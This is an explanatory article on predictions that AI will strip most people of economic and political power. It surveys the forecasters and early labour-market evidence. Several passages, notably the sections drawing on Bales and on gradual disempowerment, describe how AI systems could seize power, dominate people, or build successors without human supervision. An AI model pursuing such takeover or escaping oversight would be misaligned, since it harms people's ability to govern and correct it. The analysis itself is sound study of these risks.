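# Predictions that AI will leave most people without economic or political power, and the evidence for them

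## What would it mean for people to be disempowered by AI?

In recent years a growing number of scientists, company heads, economists and politicians have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will leave most people with little economic or political power. Writers on the subject call this disempowerment, meaning a large and lasting loss of people's ability to get what they need and to influence the decisions that govern them. The usual argument is that people's power depends on their work. Most households live mainly on wages, and employers and governments have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content because they need what those people produce and the taxes they pay. If machines did the work instead, the argument goes, ordinary people would lose their income first and their political influence soon after.

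Disempowerment overlaps with unemployment, inequality and extinction but differs from each. A person who wants a job can go without one for years and still have savings and a vote that counts. Inequality can widen a great deal while the people at the bottom keep the means to live and to remove a government. Extinction is the death of every human being, whereas *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a disempowered population could be numerous and materially prosperous.

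Researchers also use "disempowerment" in a much narrower sense. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that a chat could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. They call this situational disempowerment, and found a potential for its severe forms in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. By their definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered. Predictions about jobs and votes instead concern people who, like the prisoner, may see their situation clearly but be unable to change it.

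### Being provided for and being able to choose

Economic agency is the ability to earn, own, bargain and choose in an economy, rather than just receive support. This distinction is well established in work on women's poverty. *Understanding and Measuring Women's Economic Empowerment*, a guide from the International Center for Research on Women, defines a woman as empowered when she can both get ahead economically and make and act on decisions about money and work, neither of which a housekeeping allowance enables her to do, even if it is generous.

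Philosophers in the republican tradition, who take freedom to mean having no master, have a standard example of how someone can be comfortable and still lack agency. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, a slave has a well-meaning master who mostly leaves him alone. Suppose he also eats well. Over the years he learns to read his master's moods, and his life gets easier. But he cannot leave, and everything he has depends on the master staying kind. If a crueller heir inherits the estate, the slave loses his comfort and can do nothing about it.

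Like the slave at the master's table, a person whose labour nobody will buy and who lives on a monthly government payment depends on a provider. However large the payment, her agency depends on whether she can own what she saves, whether she has somewhere else to turn, and whether she can help to remove a government that cuts the payment. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) similarly concludes from research on financially dependent spouses and the oil-rich Gulf States that people who depend on a provider may lose the ability to cope when circumstances change, or to get out of a bad arrangement.

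Political agency is the ability of citizens to choose, constrain and remove those who govern. People can lack this ability even under a government that interferes little in their lives. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley described the American colonies as living in servitude, though they were lightly governed, because a power that could take one penny from them could take their last.

A person can hand a decision to someone else without losing control. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now refuse her a drink, but he does so on her instructions. People who let software drive a car or manage a pension likewise keep control for as long as they can change its instructions or take the task back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people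 delegate all the time, and that the serious worry begins when they permanently lose the means of revising what they have delegated.

### Power to and power over

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that people might lose. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things or, roughly, to get what one wants. Power-over is the ability to direct others, getting them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone can have power over others without disempowering them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.

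Bales builds three forms of disempowerment from these two notions. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. Incapacitation is the loss of power-to where it matters most, in getting food and shelter, forming friendships and making a decent life. The slave with the kindly master suffers domination but perhaps little incapacitation in his daily comforts. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It would also remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of those decisions.

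AI becoming very powerful would not necessarily mean that people lose power. Bales shows that the argument that it would, because any power one party gains is lost by another, confuses power-to with power-over. Domination comes at someone's expense, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while her patients grow healthy, and all of them can then do more than before. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that resources such as money and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to gather power-to.

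Powerful AI would not by itself make people powerless, but Bales identifies two ways it might lead to that. AI systems might take resources that people need, or change the world in ways that suit people badly, without giving anyone orders. Or they might seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. For this second route, the systems would have to be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to benefit the systems more than trade, which is often not the case between nations.

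The most serious versions of both routes depend on AI systems having what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading program has such a goal if it is told to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. A program told to advise on one trade within the next minute has a narrower goal, and controlling a civilisation would do little to help achieve it. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest of these assumptions speculative and the whole matter unsettled.

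Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power. His vocabulary is also useful for describing other cases, because a company or government can use AI to dominate people or deprive them of what they need to live well.

### Who would hold the power instead

Public talk about AI and power runs together outcomes with different causes, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

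Power may pass to a few people. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), writing as head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". If a handful of companies had control, the AI might work exactly as its owners intend. The problem would be who the owners are and who can restrain them, so making the AI more obedient would not help and might well make things worse. Nearly everyone would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised on Bales's definition, because he counts the whims of a single dictator as human influence.

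Power may instead pass to AI systems, in which case their owners lose it too. The systems might seize it, as in the takeovers that Bales discusses, or people might give it away one decision at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could lead people to give power away without any plot or coup. Much of the technical literature discusses such outcomes as "loss of control". Neither Bales nor Kulveit and colleagues use that framing, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places both analyses close to it.

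Or people may keep their formal rights but no longer be able to influence important decisions by using them. Elections, court hearings and shareholder meetings would still take place, but they wouldn't change the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen, in which institutions transfer important decisions to automated systems that seem more capable or more reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the bodies through which people challenge decisions and change course. This could accompany either of the other outcomes, since a ruling few might find it convenient to keep a parliament. It could also happen with nobody in charge, if AI made the world too complex for people to understand or steer, a possibility that Bales mentions but doesn't pursue. The loss of influence would be hard to see from the outside. A reasonable test is whether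 a vote, a strike or a lawsuit can still force a change that the most powerful parties do not want.

People who lose power to AI could still live well or badly. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people keep considerable wealth, and may even benefit from rapid growth, while AI systems control a growing share of the economy and make more of its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A promise that AI will make everyone wealthy addresses only absolute disempowerment.

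### The chain of claims behind most predictions

Most predictions start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves it unclear how much work counts as "most". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. Some compare AI with a typical worker and others with the best experts.

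The choice of wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. One of the eight terms, "transformative AI", means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A forecast of transformative AI already includes a large social upheaval, so forecasters cannot present the upheaval as a separate finding.

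From AGI, or something near it, the typical prediction proceeds by five claims:

1. AI can do most paid work.
2. Employers and governments use it that way.
3. People lose their earned income.
4. They then lose political influence.
5. The loss cannot be undone.

The first claim requires more than AGI as defined above, because much paid work is physical. A system that could do all of an accountant's job might still need a capable robot body to do a plumber's.

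The first claim is about whether a capability exists, and the second is about whether it is in general use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when organisations build it into their products and routines, and when it measurably affects work or politics. The gaps between them can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

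The third claim does not automatically follow from the second either. People displaced from one kind of work may find another, at better or worse wages. Work is also not the only source of income, so someone who loses a salary but owns a good share of the machines may lose very little power.

The fourth claim moves from economics to politics. In Kulveit and colleagues' version of the argument, a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little incentive to ensure that those citizens are represented. This is a claim about how rulers behave, so measuring what AI can do will not settle it. Retired people earn no wages and still vote, so losing wages does not by itself take away people's political voice.

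The fifth and strongest claim is that the loss of power would be permanent. Dependence on AI, or an interruption of human control, does not make a loss permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove permanence. Anyone making the claim has to explain why people would have no realistic way to regain power. A loss that lasted forty years and then ended would still be disempowerment, and a calamity, but it would not be permanent.

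A prediction can fail at any of the five links, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. Because the probabilities of the links multiply, a person can think each link is likely and the conclusion unlikely without contradiction.

People could still be disempowered if the chain failed, because some routes skip its first links. A small group might use AI to seize a state while most people still had jobs. AI systems might seize power for themselves, as in the takeovers that Bales examines, without mass unemployment coming first. A government might also hand its decisions to automated systems, one department after another, during a long period of rising wages. Healthy employment figures would therefore be evidence against the chain, but little evidence against these other routes.

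## Who predicts it, and what exactly do they say?

Newspapers often group together predictions about different links in this chain. Someone who expects mass unemployment may have no view about elections, and someone who fears that people will stop understanding finance may not be much concerned about jobs. Several of those making predictions also attach conditions that others tend to leave out when quoting them.

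### Employers stop needing workers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for research behind today's AI, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the rich would replace their workers with AI, so that huge numbers of people would lose their jobs while profits soared. "It will make a few people much richer and most people poorer," he said, according to Fortune. He blamed the capitalist system, not the technology, so his prediction depends on who owns the AI.

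Hinton's main evidence is the money going into AI. Fortune (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked whether such investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he said they could not. That is a reasonable guess about what investors hope for, but investors can be wrong, and they can also make money from tools that help workers produce more.

Hinton is less certain than the headlines suggest. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, covered in Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of mass unemployment*, he said that massive unemployment "seems very likely to a large number of people". He expects AI to create some jobs, but far fewer than it destroys. He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, because the next year or two are clear but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen".

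On 6 October 2025, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee wrote at his direction. They warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The number came from GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT.

The staff used a federal catalogue that gives detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all. They asked the model whether, within ten years, AI or machines could do each task fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results to get a total of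 97 million displaced workers. The predicted losses included 89% of fast food and counter workers, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

The weakest step is the conversion from tasks to jobs, which the staff do not explain. Economists define an occupation's AI exposure as the share of its tasks that current AI could do or greatly speed up. GPT-4.1 produced a guess at exposure ten years ahead, which is not the same as job loss. If machines took over two-fifths of nurses' tasks, hospitals might cut jobs or treat more patients with the same number of nurses, and the share of jobs lost would probably not be exactly two-fifths. The total also leaves out new jobs, though the staff argue that AI might take those too. A language model is also no special authority on what robots will be able to do in 2035.

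The staff acknowledge that no one knows exactly what will happen, that their analysis has all the limitations of ChatGPT, and that it represents one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. In his office's press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, Senator Bernie Sanders blamed a "handful of oligarchs". He regards the outcome as a choice and thinks Congress could prevent it. The report proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots, and seats for workers on company boards.

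Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, expects even fewer jobs and seems much less troubled by it. In 2024, in a remark that the Senate staff quote as a warning, he said that "probably none of us will have a job". People could still work as a kind of hobby if they wanted to, while AI and robots supplied any goods and services they wanted. Mint reports that he has since predicted that in "less than 20 years" most people won't need to work. According to Market Realist's *Ex-Google chief warns about major damage that AI can inflict* (2026), he also thinks that saving for retirement will become more or less pointless. In these remarks, Musk describes people who are well provided for, but he doesn't say who would own the robots or what anyone could do if the supplies stopped.

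Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has made the most detailed case. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins by explaining why earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. Even when machines do 90% of a job, he says, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, so the same labour yields ten times the output and wages can rise. Employment falls steeply only once machines do nearly everything, and then people move to other work. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and their descendants moved into factories and then offices. This is a good argument against the Senate staff's arithmetic, which assumes that most workers in a high-scoring occupation lose their jobs.

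Amodei thinks AI could follow the same pattern but would "bet pretty strongly against it". One reason is speed, though he concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. A stronger reason is the breadth of what AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a technology that disrupted only law would leave graduates the other two fields. AI could disrupt all three at once, and it could also do the new jobs that would normally replace them. The leftover tasks that used to keep people employed may not last either, because AI companies look for what their models can't do and train the next ones to do it.

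Amodei also thinks AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of intellectual ability. If so, it would hit people of lower ability hardest, whatever their trade, and retraining would not help them much. He fears they could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

Amodei responds to the usual objections. He argues that slow adoption by companies will only delay job losses, and that if people move into physical work, robots will eventually do that too. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. Economists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with people could make trading with them not worthwhile.

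He repeats his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and adds that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Later in the essay he describes the same forecast as half of these jobs "being disrupted", which is a much weaker claim because a disrupted job may still exist.

### Owners and rulers stop needing the public

Amodei treats the loss of political influence as a separate problem from unemployment. He thinks democracy ultimately rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population. If people lose that leverage, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". A small group could then use its wealth to control government policy without breaking the law or using force.

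Amodei illustrates how concentrated wealth already is by comparing Musk with John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of US national output. The same share today would be around $600 billion, and Amodei put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. He imagines AI and chip companies earning about $3 trillion a year and creating personal fortunes in the trillions. These figures support his worry about rich people buying influence. They are much weaker evidence for his claim about leverage, because Rockefeller needed many workers and Musk's companies do too. He mostly cites other people's writing for that claim, though he worries that the process has already begun.

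Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes how AI could let rulers govern without people's cooperation, whatever happens to wages. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A ruler with armed drones that required no soldiers, and software that could read everyone's messages, would not need their cooperation. Amodei says personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy could also help such a ruler. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

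Dex Hunter-Torricke predicts that most people will lose both economic and political power. He led communications at Google DeepMind until October 2025 and has since joined the British Treasury's board as a non-executive member, according to City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*. In his February 2026 essay *Another Future is Possible*, he predicts that profits will explode as labour costs fall and that workers' share of output will shrink. By mid-century, he writes, the result would look like "economic speciation". An elite would enjoy luxury, AI-enhanced abilities and longer lives, while a global majority would have its economic prospects, health care and political power "permanently curtailed".

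Hunter-Torricke's forecast applies only if societies stay "on this trajectory", and he thinks they have roughly ten years to change course, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income. He also expects poorer countries to be unable to compete with AI-powered services and to have to accept whatever terms the owners of AI offer. He explains clearly enough why he expects inequality, but he gives no separate reason why the majority's loss of political power would be permanent. Very unequal societies have sometimes changed course after much longer than ten years.

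### People stop understanding what governs them

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, warned in 2016 and 2017 that AI might create a "useless class" of people whom nobody would have reason to employ. By autumn 2026 his main fear had become that people would lose the ability to understand the systems they live under, which he called "collective dementia".

In an interview with Daniel Stach for Czech Television, which NDTV Profit and Business Today both reported, Harari said that a cow can recognise a human being but cannot understand the bank transfers and bond markets through which people buy and sell cattle. He said that in "10 or 20 years" people would understand an AI-run financial system no better. Stach first suggested the interview's best-known line, "We are the cows of the future", and Harari agreed with it.

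Harari argues that people came to dominate the planet by building bureaucracies such as banks, courts and governments, which let millions of strangers cooperate. But bureaucracy, he says, does not come naturally to a species that evolved in the forest. He calls AI systems "bureaucratic natives" because they can, for example, remember every transaction at a bank, which no employee can. He expects them to take over finance and law and then make both too complicated for people to follow.

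Most people don't understand bond markets now, but they can still vote. They rely on regulators, judges and journalists who do understand, and who can make a bank explain itself. Harari's prediction would mean a real loss of power only if those specialists could no longer follow what was happening either. The comparison with cattle also suggests more than his argument supports, because cattle would belong to the farmer even if they understood bond markets, and people can fail to understand finance without being controlled by anyone. Harari is also vague about details. When Stach asked how anyone would buy bread once AI had replaced today's money, Harari said that nobody knows.

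### AI outranks people

Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to NDTV Profit. He means this as a warning, and he backs technology to link human brains with computers so that people keep some advantage. The comparison fits his remarks about optional work, since people would live comfortably without jobs, but only for as long as the AI treated them kindly.

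Hinton has a more hopeful comparison. The Indian Express quotes him telling a conference in Las Vegas that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even after it becomes more powerful than they are.

The most widely signed document on the subject is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

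The phrase "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" appears in a paragraph of context above the statement, in a list of concerns that also includes lost liberties, national security and possible extinction. The statement itself contains no prediction about work or power. Someone could sign it because they feared extinction, even if they thought the worry about jobs was silly, or because they wanted the public to have a say first. So a signature doesn't show that someone predicts mass disempowerment, though some signatories do.

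*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Others who signed include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; the actor Stephen Fry; and Harari. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatures at the launch, and the institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Many of the same people had signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but AI companies largely ignored it.

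### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand over power. Early that month, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for people's "agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither Altman nor Wang named Anthropic.

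According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei share a view about superintelligent AI. Sources familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among them that humans will and should safely hand over authority to it, and should not fight to keep it. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has always supported human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve human control. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the idea is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

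Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides faster or better than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument rules out government by AI.

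He then distinguished governing from doing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His views on automating such tasks are "mixed", and he would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He also wants limits on AI systems building their own successors, though he did not say where the limits should be. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times noted that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

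The distinction is sensible, and it resembles Pettit's point that Andrea stays in control when she hands Bob the keys on her own terms. It is hardest to apply when the task is itself part of governing. Software that decides who receives a disability benefit does a specific job, but it also exercises power over the claimants. If officials approve thousands of its decisions a day without reading them, it is hard to say they still govern. Amodei acknowledges there are many hard cases and thinks no single body should settle them all.

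Some of his earlier remarks fit the distinction better than others. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which can be read as referring to tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. That sounds much more like governing, although it was a forecast, not a recommendation. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address either remark.

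Amodei also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier. But in the remarks that started the argument, neither Altman nor Wang named a decision that his own company would refuse to automate.

### People who reject the predictions

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford about its social and economic effects. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that fears of AI systems coming alive, resenting their exploitation and wiping out humanity are "complete and absolute nonsense". He would rather people worried about cybersecurity and product liability, and he expects AI to make human craft more valuable. His criticism is aimed at the idea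 of an AI uprising, but Hinton's prediction about jobs depends only on employers wanting to save money, and Harari explicitly says that killer robots are not his main worry.

President Trump's remarks are harder to interpret. In September 2026 he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference. The Indian Express quotes Trump telling the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". A headline in Business Today's *Machine vs. man* instead applies the word "hoax" to the public backlash against data centres. On either reading, Trump was arguing that slowing American AI would help China, and was not discussing wages or voters' influence. Huang rejects predictions of an apocalypse as insufficiently scientific, but he expects AI to affect every existing job.

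In May 2026 Altman said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, in the same week that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale. The two statements are compatible, since something unlikely can still be a real possibility, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) presented the companies as opposing camps. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an interview reported by Ma (2026) that the number of jobs AI could do without help from people is "vanishingly small". She was describing the present, while her brother Dario, who also thought that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, was mostly describing the next few years.

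The economist Alex Imas offers a reason to think that people would still find work after extensive automation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes his "relational sector", made up of jobs in which customers pay for contact with another person. Home espresso machines are now widespread, yet there are more coffee shops and baristas than ever, because people want the experience as well as the coffee. This is good evidence that automation can raise demand for human service. But coffee shop customers mostly earn their money in other jobs, so the example cannot show what would happen if AI took over most of those jobs.

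### The claims side by side

The most alarming of these predictions usually can't be checked, because they lack a date, something to count or observe, or both.

| Speaker | How people would lose (or keep) power | Horizon | Can the claim be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Owners replace workers with AI and keep the profits | None; he sees clearly only a year or two ahead | Partly: unemployment and profits are measurable, but he sets no deadline |
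| Senate HELP Committee minority staff, for Sanders | Companies replace 97 million US jobs | Ten years, to 2035 | Yes, by occupation, though the staff call it one possible future |
| Musk, on work | AI and robots make jobs optional | Less than 20 years | Yes, eventually |
| Musk, on pets | Superintelligence outranks people | None | No |
| Amodei, on work | AI replaces human labour in general | One to five years for half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Yes, if "displace" means that the jobs disappear |
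| Amodei, on democracy | People lose their economic leverage | None | Only through indirect signs |
| Hunter-Torricke | An elite captures the gains from AI | Mid-century, with about ten years to change course | Not soon, though a falling share of income for workers would be an early sign |
| Harari | AI runs finance and law in ways people cannot follow | 10 or 20 years | Partly: regulators either can or cannot explain what banks do |
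| Future of Life Institute statement | Superintelligence could make people economically obsolete | None for the harm; companies aim to build it in the coming decade | No: it lists concerns and makes no forecast |
| Imas | People keep working, in jobs that customers want a person to do | None | Yes, from employment and pay in those jobs |
| Trump | Robots "will not be taking over" | None | Only a takeover could prove him wrong |

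## How much paid work has AI taken over so far?

By the end of 2026, AI could do several hours of skilled computer work without help, and hundreds of millions of people were using it. Yet US unemployment was only 4%, and layoffs were rare. The clearest sign of trouble is that American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

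### What AI can do at work

Some of the most detailed figures on AI doing difficult paid work come from OpenAI, which measures how its researchers use AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

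Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis.

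These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. As people learn which tasks agents do well, they will probably give them more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents are no better. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would lower the success rate.

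People still do a lot of the work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and the researchers who did the model's initial training credited people with all the central ideas they identified. Infobae reported that some of the researchers told OpenAI they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

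AI research may be an unusually easy case, because computers can check much of it and the people doing it also build the tools. Evidence from a wider range of occupations is older. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, GDPval, on which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved a great deal since. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. But a benchmark defines each task in advance, and working out what needs doing is a large part of many jobs.

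All of this is work at a computer. On the 0-to-1 exposure scale that Frank and colleagues use, computer and mathematical occupations score 0.74 and construction scores 0.07. The scale rates what language models can help with, so construction's low score doesn't measure whether robots could do the work.

### From ability to job loss

People have taken up AI quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 put the share of American workers using AI at close to half.

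Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 and found that 67% used AI daily or several times a week. The sample leans towards large firms and covers only manufacturing and information businesses, so the share of all German managers who use AI this often may well be lower.

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much work it does, because a clerk who asks a chatbot to reword one email a week counts the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day.

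An employer may also have good reason not to use AI for a task it can do. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, treat the decision as a comparison of costs. Suppose a task takes a person one hour at an hourly wage *w*. AI can do it for a computing cost *c*, which includes failed attempts, but someone then has to spend a fraction *v* of an hour checking and correcting the result. Using AI saves money only if

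*c* + *vw* < *w*, or equivalently *c* < (1 − *v*)*w*.

The average private-sector worker in the United States earns about $38 an hour. If AI does a task that would take that worker an hour, and the worker spends half an hour checking the result, the AI has to cost less than $19 to save money. If checking takes fifty minutes, it has to cost less than about $6. A model can therefore be very good at a task and still not save money, because finding its mistakes is expensive.

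The price of computing also matters. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, nearly eight times what the average American earns in an eight-hour day. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its researchers' time is worth a lot to it, but few employers would spend $2,400 a day to speed up a clerk's work.

Employers that use AI may dismiss people, hire fewer, or produce more with the same staff. Ryan Close, who runs Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes home cocktail machines, has chosen to hire less. He uses AI for forecasting and for finding people to promote his machines, and plans no layoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Layoff counts don't include jobs that a company never creates.

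Close says AI lets him replace senior executives with junior staff, and the senior share of his workforce has fallen from half to 10% in five years. Part of that fall must have another cause, since ChatGPT is only four years old. Most managers seem to expect the opposite. Those in Rost and Stephany's survey thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners considerably more.

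### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has already started taking over paid work is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that Erik Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

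Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure in two ways. First, they used scores from an earlier study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated how far language models could do or speed up each task in the federal catalogue that the Senate staff also used. They ranked the occupations by score and split them into five groups. Their second measure tracks how often people actually ask Claude for help with an occupation's tasks, and whether they hand the task over completely or work on it with Claude.

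Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

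The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If a graduate takes a warehouse job instead of becoming a programmer, that widens the gap both by lowering employment in the more exposed jobs and by raising it in the less exposed ones. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

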